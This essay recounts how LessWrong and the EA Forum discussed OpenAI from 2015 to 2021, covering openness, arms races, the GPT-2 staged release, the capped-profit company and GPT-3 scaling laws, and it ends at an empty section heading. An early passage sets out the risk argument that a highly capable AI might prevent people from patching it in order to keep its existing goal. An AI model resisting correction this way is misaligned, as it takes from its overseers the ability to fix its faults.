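# How LessWrong and the EA Forum discussed OpenAI, 2019 to 2021

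## OpenAI and the two forums before 2019

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public websites where people post essays and argue about them. Many of their users think advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT. Between 2019 and 2021 it held back and then released the language model GPT-2, set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit, published the far larger GPT-3, and lost the employees who later founded its rival Anthropic. Forum users discussed these events as they happened, continuing an argument that had begun within a week of OpenAI's founding in December 2015. Much of what they wrote in those years is hard to understand without knowing that earlier argument.

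### The two forums

LessWrong is a forum about AI and how to reason well. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, it grew out of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work, opened in 2018 and shares posts with LessWrong.

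The EA Forum is the main public forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and choose their donations or careers accordingly. Many of them care mostly about poverty or farm animals. The movement also works on AI because AI could cause human extinction, and by the movement's usual reasoning, removing even a small chance of extinction would do a lot of good for the resources spent.

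Anyone can register and post on either site, under a real name or a pseudonym. Besides ordinary essays, the sites have linkposts, which mainly point to a page elsewhere for discussion, and question threads, which separate answers from general comments. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. Votes from users who have collected a lot of karma count for more. Karma is therefore a decent guide to what regular users liked, but not to how many people read something. It also keeps changing for years as later readers vote.

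Many users knew OpenAI's staff personally. OpenAI was small, with 60 full-time researchers and engineers by its own count around 2017. Ben Hoffman, who attacked the whole project in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), mentioned there that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI safety researcher, was his former housemate. Open Philanthropy (2017), a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, disclosed that Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, advised it and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A commenter under Hoffman's post, writing as Aceso Under Glass, admitted to knowing things through Amodei that could not be shared in a public thread. Critics of OpenAI were therefore often criticising a friend's employer, and some of the people best placed to judge the company could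 not discuss it freely.

### What the users were afraid of

The fear starts from the assumption that researchers will eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and then systems well beyond that. Such a system will pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. Getting the goals right is hard because computers follow their instructions, which tend to differ a little from what the programmer wanted. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander, whom many LessWrong users read, gave the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally sent people over a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch Google Maps, but a system more capable than its makers might prevent a patch because it would interfere with the system's existing goal.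 If the system succeeded, the result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which forum users call an existential risk.

The speed of progress determines how long people would have to catch such mistakes. If AI improves gradually past the human level, people can find and fix the faults in weaker systems. In a "hard" or "fast" takeoff, AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in perhaps a month, and people may have only one chance to get it right.

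This is why forum users distinguish safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, from capabilities research, which makes them more powerful. (In 2017 some called the latter "capacity research".) If capabilities advance faster than safety, the dangerous machine is built before anyone knows how to control it, so a laboratory that advances both can do more harm than good. The line is blurry in practice, and OpenAI later called the separation a "false dichotomy" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, crediting its best safety work to its most capable models. But much of the argument on the forums depends on the distinction holding at least roughly.

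### Alexander's case against open AI

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts and code (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (OpenAI, 2024).

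Altman and Musk explained the openness in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. They feared a single AI controlled by one owner, and thought that many AIs with different owners would keep the occasional bad actor in check. In a private message to Musk in May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman had doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and suggested that someone other than Google should do it first.

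Alexander's post appeared six days after the announcement and eventually drew 798 comments on his own blog. Levy had asked whether OpenAI might empower a Dr. Evil. Alexander thought this was the wrong villain, because a Dr. Evil who could control a superintelligence would already have solved the hard part. He proposed a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. The hope was that the best researchers would see the stakes and all join Dr. Good. But Alexander argued that if Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI, so open publication lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon that happens.

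Alexander weighed this against the benefit of openness, protection against a monopoly. He granted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. But he argued that a monopoly would then be tolerable, because governments break up companies, competitors appear, and software gets copied. In his view, a company could overpower a government only if its AI became more powerful than the army before anyone noticed. That would mean takeoff was fast, in which case nobody should be sharing the designs.

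Alexander's argument depends mainly on a hard takeoff, and his evidence for one was suggestive at best. He pointed out that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He guessed that once researchers had built an AI as intelligent as a cow, they might only need to simulate more neurons to get the rest of the way. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff can accept the rest of his argument and still side with OpenAI.

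OpenAI's leaders took the post seriously in private. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk on January 2, 2016 and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, according to a court document reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk the same day that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup", so two weeks after Alexander's post the two had privately agreed that the openness was temporary. OpenAI did not publish their exchange until 2024.

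### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that worked only on risk, and that it was better to be involved in OpenAI's decisions. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, but was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements".

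The size of the grant startled readers who followed AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, a sixtieth as much, and its larger 2017 grant to MIRI, described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), was still only $3.75 million over three years.

Sarah Constantin, commenting under Hoffman's post, wrote that the OpenAI grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She also complained that when a funder gives money to influence an organisation privately, outsiders can hardly check whether it worked, a problem the disclosures did not address. Aceso Under Glass replied that Open Philanthropy had never claimed to run a fair contest, and that most of the other leading laboratories could not take donations anyway. Hoffman was less bothered by the friendships than by the strategy of giving money to whoever already had the most. In the comments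 on his *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, later that April, he also rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy just had $30 million to spend on AI and nowhere else to spend it, since its own write-up presented the partnership as the purpose of the grant. A commenter in a later EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, remembered Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than a sale, and added that a board member's influence is hard to establish.

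### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman published his post on his blog and on LessWrong in early April 2017, just after the grant. In his account, people like Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. Musk believed them and at first hoped that a colony on Mars would serve as a refuge, until Hassabis remarked that AI would follow people there. Musk then helped to found OpenAI, so, as Hoffman saw it, money meant to solve the problem went to making it worse.

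The argument is a dilemma, and its first case assumes that OpenAI's research does lead towards superintelligence. DeepMind had been the clear leader, and a team with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work. A credible competitor takes that lead away. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each has a reason to skimp on safety to get there first, and each hurries more when it sees the other hurrying. Hoffman argued that this holds however dangerous one thinks DeepMind was to begin with. Publishing the results makes the problem worse because it helps more competitors join the race, some of whom may not care about safety at all.

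Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead to superintelligence. Even then, he argued, OpenAI would do damage by presenting ordinary AI research as the way to reach safe superintelligence, because this would draw money, talent and the attention of people like Karnofsky away from groups such as MIRI that work directly on the long-run problem.

Hoffman praised Christiano's care and called the sharing of weak AI a public good. He did not think OpenAI's people were fools or frauds, but he could not see why the two kinds of work belonged in one organisation. He reported that nobody he had asked in the AI risk community would defend OpenAI's original conception as their own opinion.

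### The replies

Several commenters disputed the idea that OpenAI and DeepMind were the only two serious competitors. One wrote that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI research groups before OpenAI existed, and that no sensible definition would include OpenAI but exclude them. Hoffman partly conceded the point, saying that perhaps Hassabis was just very good at self-promotion, but added that Open Philanthropy had also picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two that mattered. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but blamed DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. He thought that humiliating defeat had done far more to spur China, Japan and Korea than anything OpenAI had published. He saw faster safety research as the only hope, and considered OpenAI "a massive boon" to it. These replies considerably reduce OpenAI's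 share of the blame, but don't rule it out.

Christiano, speaking for himself, gave a longer answer. He agreed that coordination is harder among N+1 groups than among N, but thought that a sufficiently well-intentioned new group was about as likely to help coordination as to harm it. He suggested that the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed than the other groups to making AI go well. He asked whether Hoffman, in Musk's position and expecting Google and DeepMind to act destructively, would really have left it to them and hoped for the best.

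This was the best question in the thread, and Hoffman didn't quite answer it. He replied that if OpenAI was only one laboratory among many, its main effect was to attract "unjustified buzz", which would slow safety work more than AI in general. He had shifted his complaint from the race to the diversion of attention.

Christiano thought little was at stake in the question of openness, because access to the research results of 2017 would matter much less for future competitors than access to computing hardware and skilled people. He also admitted that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment, the part of safety research aimed at giving AI the goals its makers intend.

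A technical disagreement lay behind this. Christiano wanted to work on aligning AI built with roughly the machine learning methods that already existed, and put the odds that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50". MIRI's researchers thought it almost certainly could not. Hoffman thought MIRI was probably right that AGI needed a different kind of safety work, and Constantin worried that OpenAI's prominence would teach a generation of engineers that AI safety was ordinary machine learning and would not hurt their careers. OpenAI was a sensible place for safety researchers if Christiano was right but a well-funded distraction if MIRI was, and nobody in the thread could settle who was right.

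Jeffrey Ladish made a more practical case for OpenAI. He argued that the people who eventually build AGI will listen to safety researchers who have also advanced the field, and that MIRI could never earn that kind of credibility. Another commenter made a similar point, and Hoffman replied to that commenter that respectful talk about safety was not enough and that some of those researchers would have to do safety research. A comment under *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong supported Ladish's point about credibility. The user reported that most machine learning researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as cranks, and that one he knew was more afraid of being murdered by rationalists than of AI. A long quarrel about death threats followed and took up much of the discussion.

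Other commenters said that OpenAI was already open in name only. Hoffman still argued that if an organisation publicly promises something harmful, people should object to the promise, whatever insiders hint in private. Sutskever's email has since shown that the hints were accurate. It also supports Hoffman's complaint, since the public promise was partly a way to recruit people.

### What the 2018 Charter answered

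In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". LessWrong users who wrote about the Charter at the time found it encouraging, and one wondered why nobody else on the site had mentioned it. Ten months later OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2.

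This met Alexander's main objection and the part of Hoffman's about handing results to careless strangers. It did not address Hoffman's complaint that OpenAI existed as a competitor at all, so LessWrong users could take up his question again in August 2020. If anything, the Charter strengthened that complaint, because in it OpenAI declared that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI turned out.

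OpenAI did address the race, with an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was a real concession to the people who feared a race, but OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified. The promise also applied only when AGI was close, so Hoffman's two hurrying teams could cut corners for years before then. OpenAI's revised principles of 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

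Publishing less also did nothing about the diversion of money and talent from groups like MIRI, and it carried its own risk. A LessWrong commenter had pointed out in 2017 that someone who suspects a rival of working on a secret breakthrough will start a secret project too, or try to steal the rival's. Christiano had argued that openness among competitors would make them more cooperative if they actually practised it. OpenAI could stop Dr. Amoral from downloading a design by keeping it secret, but the secrecy could still give DeepMind a reason to hurry.

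## 2019: GPT-2's staged release, the capped-profit company and Microsoft's investment

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it, the first time it had acted on the Charter's warning about publishing less. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

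OpenAI explained the decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It did not list runaway AI among the dangers. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size, and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment. It knew that other researchers could build their own copies, but hoped a delay would give the field time to discuss when to hold research back.

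MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some AI researchers thought the staged release was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, found that the second view dominated the news and Twitter. He thought OpenAI was doing what its Charter had said it would do. As an April Fools' joke, the LessWrong team trained the small version of GPT-2 on the site's posts and comments, let it post comments on April 1, and then banned it.

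OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (It had originally reported the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.) During the staged release, it looked for misuse and gave four outside research institutions access to the larger models.

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers tested by Cornell researchers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. In a later test, the full model scored 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda, but there was little sign that anyone was doing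 so. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the staged release, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found that people discussing misuse on public forums lacked the skill to carry it out. They thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI couldn't see what governments or organised criminals were doing, so this is weak evidence about the most capable users.

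### Connor Leahy's copy

In early June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it on July 1 unless someone changed his mind. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on it, and between 600 and 800 euros on creating the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. That doesn't include the free computing power he got from Google, which he valued at around $43,000, according to Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with the people involved. Leahy's hardware was so weak that he had almost given up when Google's staff asked him for feedback and then offered him better machines.

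Leahy told Shevlane he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed. He thought of himself as a hacker, distrusted authority, and found the project more attractive because OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem scary. He also argued that releasing the model might push people to deal with online misinformation sooner. He set out his reasons at length, asked readers for counterarguments, and said he had read every reply.

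OpenAI responded within a day. Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for about an hour. Clark went into more detail about possible misuse than OpenAI had in public, using Russia's online disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy found them friendly and took the risks more seriously afterwards, but still leaned towards publishing.

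Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, then persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but worried that somebody would eventually build a dangerous AI system and need time to test it while competitors pressed ahead. Researchers would be more likely to take that time if the field already respected people who delayed a release out of caution, even when the caution later looked excessive. OpenAI was trying to start such a custom, and Leahy was about to become the first well-known person to break it.

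Six days after his first essay, Leahy published a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, in which he reversed his decision and said he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of his original argument about GPT-2 itself.

Pace shared the essay on LessWrong that month and was delighted. He thought the AI field had avoided the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. Suppose ten groups can publish a model, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen without anyone being malicious or unusually careless. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group,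 so the problem gets worse as more groups become able to act. One remedy, which Leahy had roughly followed, is for each group to hold back when most of the others disagree with it, even if it still thinks it's right.

### The objections to Pace's account

The copy didn't work very well and was weaker than the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI had already released publicly. The LessWrong user 9eB1 pointed this out and concluded that withholding the copy was purely symbolic. Pace corrected his post and admitted that he had formed most of his opinions while believing the copy was as good as the original. Leahy agreed that withholding it was symbolic. In a comment under his own essay, he wrote that when he discovered the failure, he at first thought he might as well publish. He held back to show good faith, because he believed somebody would someday succeed.

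9eB1 also doubted that arguments alone had changed Leahy's mind, since he changed it after prestigious people took him seriously. 9eB1 suspected that Leahy would have published out of spite if strangers had made the same points rudely on 4chan. 9eB1 added that the failed copy must have been embarrassing and that a high-minded essay about restraint was a good way out. Pace granted that status plays some part in most decisions but didn't think it was the main cause here. He pointed out that the most prestigious people Leahy spoke to were at OpenAI, and an hour with them hadn't changed his decision. Pace also noted that Leahy had replied seriously to critics on Twitter and elsewhere who were mostly being snide.

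Pace's point about the OpenAI call is good, but Leahy's later interview gives 9eB1 some support. Leahy admired MIRI, where Shlegeris worked, and told Shevlane he hadn't wanted to be the "famous case" of someone who refused to cooperate. That is hard to separate from concern for his reputation, but Shlegeris's argument was that a well-known example would influence other researchers, so it would have been odd for Leahy to ignore how he would look.

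Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum, since he could still have published his reasoning later. Pace answered that Shlegeris would never have contacted Leahy without the public post, which Shlegeris confirmed, and that a public change of mind did more to establish the custom. The commenter replied that Leahy couldn't have known any of this beforehand, but would have been content with a few days of private notice, so the disagreement was small. Shevlane later learned that Leahy had emailed OpenAI at the same time as he posted.

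Pace's larger hope ended about ten weeks later, in August 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a working model the same size as the full GPT-2. They too had used free computing power from Google, worth about $500,000, though Gokaslan thought someone patient could do it for under $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google's team had asked them to release the model quietly, to avoid more publicity like Leahy's. Google wanted researchers to build large models on its chips, so it had a commercial reason to help people get around OpenAI's restrictions. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

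This is roughly what the theory of the curse predicts. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and persuading one student left the others free to act. Still, the attempt at restraint had some effect. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 held back their larger models out of deference to OpenAI, and Nvidia kept an even bigger one private. Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success, estimating that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

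### The capped-profit company

OpenAI was raising money to speed up its own work while asking other researchers to be patient. On March 11, 2019, it announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and salaries, and that no existing legal form allowed it to raise so much while keeping its mission first. OpenAI LP could therefore pay investors and employees a capped return, and anything above the cap belonged to the original nonprofit.

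The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors.

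The other safeguard was that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own stakes in the company, and those members couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came before their returns. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the board with Open Philanthropy's grant, was still a member. But OpenAI left the details open to revision, writing that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

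Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI on July 22. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI's plans for making money had changed considerably since March, when it had hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to make a return. It now planned to cover its costs by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies" rather than building a product, which would mean changing its focus.

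### A quiet reception

Forum users wrote little about the capped-profit company or Microsoft's investment. On LessWrong, a user posted *[Link] OpenAI LP*, with three short extracts from the announcement, and nobody commented. On the EA Forum, EdoArad (2019) linked to news of the investment in *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI*, which received 21 karma and two comments. Users may have discussed the changes under posts on other subjects, and many of them knew OpenAI's staff and could ask them directly. But Leahy's decision about a model weaker than one already public drew far more argument than either thread.

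In one of the two EA Forum comments, jpaddison guessed that Microsoft would get much of the billion back by selling OpenAI computing power, and that Microsoft wanted early access to the technology more than a financial return. jpaddison also thought OpenAI was "trying to give the appearance" that the nonprofit board was still in charge and the focus was still on safety. The other commenter, atlasunshrugged, worried that OpenAI would spend less on safety and more on commercial applications, but thought this was fair for a company with shareholders. atlasunshrugged had also noticed OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman saying on the technology forum Hacker News that OpenAI might keep more of its work private for commercial use. This gave OpenAI a second reason for secrecy, in addition to the danger of misuse it had cited when withholding GPT-2.

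People elsewhere were much louder. Alex Irpan wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* on March 12, 2019, the day after the announcement, but kept it mostly to himself because there was so much yelling. He put it on his blog only later, when he reread it and still agreed with most of it. Irpan thought the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing. If AGI might come soon and would take huge amounts of computing power, OpenAI had to raise money to have any influence, and the structure was a sensible attempt to protect the mission. People who thought AGI was far off couldn't believe that OpenAI was sincere, so they saw the argument as an excuse for staying solvent.

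Irpan himself had given AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and by the time he published he had moved that date forward to 2035. He trusted OpenAI to do interesting research and was mildly in favour. But he also repeated the critics' best questions: if OpenAI could turn from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, what would stop it from going further, and how did anyone know that the cap wouldn't rise from 100 times to 1,000?

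### What became of the cap and the board

Users discussed the capped-profit structure again in August 2020, in a LessWrong thread about whether OpenAI's work increased existential risk. Vaniver found the structure encouraging and thought the nonprofit board's control mattered more than the cap. adamShimi, who had started the thread, worried about the influence of money. Vaniver's ranking makes sense for someone worried about extinction, because the board can decide whether to release a dangerous system, while the cap affects only who gets the profits.

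The cap lasted about six years. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) recounts that in late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have moved control from the nonprofit to the business and reportedly removed the limits on returns. Critics including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. The two officials blocked the part that would have sidelined the nonprofit's board, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. When OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, however, its investors got ordinary shares with no cap. Until recently, every investor's claim on future profits had been capped, as Levine (2025) noted in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, according to a Japanese summary of TechCrunch's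 report.

The change partly helped the nonprofit, which now gains from any rise in OpenAI's value. Under the cap, it depended on profits large enough to exceed the investors' ceilings. But the investor in the earlier example would now keep the whole $3 billion. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that success would bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it owed its investors and staff. If that prediction is right, the nonprofit gave up most of the money. adamShimi's worry was well founded on this point, and so was the question about 1,000 times, though returns now have no cap at all.

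The nonprofit board still controls the company on paper. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a Class N share that lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

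The board may not be able to use its power in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Weiss argues that this weakness is built into such structures. Directors who represent the public may have the votes, but investors, partners and founders control the money, computing power and knowledge that the company needs. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise collapse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) similarly concludes that nonprofit control gave OpenAI legitimacy without constraining it much. The boards of the Foundation and the company also have almost the same members,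 so one can hardly act as an independent check on the other.

Weiss is just as sceptical about caps. A limit on profits does little to restrain an investor who mainly wants early access to technology or a large customer for its other products, which is how jpaddison had described Microsoft in 2019. It may even do harm, because an investor with less to gain in the long run has less reason to make sacrifices today, including those that caution requires. Weiss also warns that unusual structures can make it harder for responsible companies to attract the capital and staff they need. The cap didn't deter OpenAI's most important backer, since Microsoft invested four months after it was introduced, but Microsoft had little reason to mind the cap if jpaddison was right about what it wanted.

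Vaniver was right that the nonprofit's control mattered more than the profit cap, and the attorneys general preserved that control, though not the cap. But Vaniver's optimism depended on the board being able to overrule investors and employees, and the board failed the one time it tried, in 2023.

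## 2019 to 2021: GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI became a capped-profit company largely to pay for computing power, because some of its leaders expected neural networks to become far more capable just by getting larger. GPT-2 was an early test of that idea. In February 2019 the LessWrong user jimrandomh asked what GPT-2 meant for AI timelines, the forum's term for estimates of when AGI will arrive. Other users argued about what a program trained only to predict words could learn.

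One such argument took place under a short LessWrong post, *Implications of GPT-2*. The poster thought a better version of GPT-2 might pass for a human in a written conversation. Some text on the internet is intelligent, so a program that predicts it well enough has to work out what an intelligent person would write next. People could then have it continue a discussion among AI safety researchers, and perhaps produce useful research.

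A sceptical commenter doubted that GPT-2 could even sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2. Another user replied that the small public version produced lists "somewhat more sorted than not". The sceptic then realised that sorting was a poor test, since "2,3" is probably more common than "3,2" in web text and GPT-2 could succeed by imitation. They proposed finding the median of 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8 instead, and predicted that GPT-2 would get such questions wrong at least a fifth of the time. The reply was that GPT-2 picks at random among likely continuations, so it could fail that often even if it gave the right answer by far the highest probability.

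Commenters then argued about moving goalposts, and after GPT-3 came out, someone added that it could do arithmetic without any special training. The sceptic's prediction was only about GPT-2, and nobody in the thread reported testing it properly. But it turned out to be a poor example of what this kind of program would struggle with, since current models find medians without trouble.

### GPT-3 and the scaling law

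OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but was otherwise much the same kind of program. The computing power used to train it cost roughly $5 million.

GPT-3 surprised people by how it handled new tasks. Normally, a researcher would adapt a language model to a specific task by training it further on many examples, which changes its parameters. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text the model continues. If the prompt listed France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, and ended with Brazil, GPT-3 would supply the capital. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt defined the made-up verb "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used the word in a sensible sentence about a little sister playing tag.

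OpenAI had some reason to expect that a larger model would do better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had measured how a model's prediction error, or loss, depends on its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. It fell along a smooth curve called a power law as each of these three factors increased, and some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as the network's width and depth hardly affected it.

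For computing power, the curve that fits the GPT-3 results is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Multiplying C by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.048), or about 0.80. A hundredfold increase in computing power therefore lowers the loss by about 20%, to 1.39. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 18% to 25%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much computing power.

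The returns to size and data are small. With the exponents in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Scaling curves only summarize past measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as patterns that hold locally and can differ between settings, and includes a floor below which the loss never falls.

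Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model on relatively little data. That advice lasted about two years, until DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been training their large models on too little data. But forum users mostly argued about whether a 20% fall in loss makes a model slightly better at prediction or much more intelligent, which the curve couldn't show.

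### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who often commented on LessWrong, thought that making models larger could make them much more intelligent. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 appeared, defends the view that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied on an enormous scale. On this view, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it's the easiest way to do well on everything at once.

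Gwern's argument starts with what a model must learn to predict text. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the model has learned which words go together, and its sentences begin to mean something. People score about 0.7. The remaining difference between the model and people consists of mistakes that rarely affect the next letter but take some understanding to avoid, such as having a dead character speak or ice cream melt in a freezer. Gwern calculated that a model that always got "he" and "she" right would beat one that guessed between them by less than 0.02 bits per character. If he was right, a small drop in error could reflect a large improvement in understanding.

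Gwern admitted that this argument had never convinced him by itself. Computer scientists know of several methods that would produce intelligence on an impossibly large computer, and predicting text might have been another such method. GPT-3 changed his mind because it worked at a price someone could afford. He had expected the gains to start shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't. GPT-3 had also become good at learning tasks from a prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

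He overstated one piece of evidence when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits, but the second appears to be in natural-logarithm units. In the same units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. The correction helps his case, since it means the new abilities came from a smaller improvement in prediction.

Gwern expected models with trillions of parameters to be both affordable and useful. He doubted that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. He was right about the technology and, for a couple of years, about the organisations. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, he reported that "the curves have not bent" and that several companies had built their own versions of GPT-3. He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to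 let the public use their best models directly. He later marked this as his most important mistake, because the success of ChatGPT frightened them into doing so. His 2020 question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race now has a note beside it, dated October 2025, that reads "Roughly, yes."

### nostalgebraist's doubts

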